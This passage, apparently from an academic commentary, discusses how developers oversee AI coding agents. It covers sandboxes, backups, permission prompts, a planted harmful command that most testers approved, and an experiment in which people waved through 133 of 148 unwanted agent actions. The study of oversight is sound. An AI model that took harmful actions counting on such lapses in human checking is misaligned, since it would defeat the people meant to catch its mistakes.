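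They distinguish three levels of decision. The first is the choice itself, such as which path to take. The second is how to make the choice, such as by following a rule, taking small steps, or delegating it to someone else. The third is what the decision is about, including the goals and the available options. Trusting an AI's recommendation is a form of delegation, so it is only one of several ways to make a choice. They argue that calibration makes sense in a "small world", where the options and possible outcomes are known and an answer can be checked. In a "large world", some options or outcomes are unknown, and nobody can say what the correct advice would have been.

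Much of what developers do with coding agents fits this account. They write rules in advance, confine the agent to a sandbox, and keep backups so that they can undo mistakes. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A developer who can undo an action doesn't have to judge as precisely how likely it is to go wrong. Benk and Sokol's complaint that supervisors can only approve or dismiss also applies to permission requests. Deleting old branches of a project, for example, may be technically safe but not what the user meant, and a yes-or-no button gives them little help in working that out.

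The planted command is a harder case for their argument. Testers should have refused it, and most did not. They needed to check the command, not renegotiate the goals of the task. Ordinary questions about reliance, such as how often people accept harmful actions and what makes them check, are therefore the right ones here, although a low catch rate reflects attention as much as trust.

Trust is also relevant when a developer decides whether to switch off permission requests. The developer has to estimate how often the agent will attempt something harmful, and how often they would notice if it asked first. This resembles Lee and Moray's comparison of trust in a machine with confidence in oneself. Benk and Sokol accept that trust is relevant, and say they object only to its use as a general-purpose framework. This claim is persuasive, but it is weaker than the one in their title. The coding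 evidence shows that trust leaves out important parts of the decision, but none of it shows that studying trust has made people and agents work together less well.

Asking people to choose a strategy does not guarantee better decisions, either. In another condition of Yan's experiment, people set standing rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people who set them stopped fewer unwanted actions than people who decided on every action separately. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people had approved 133 when asked.
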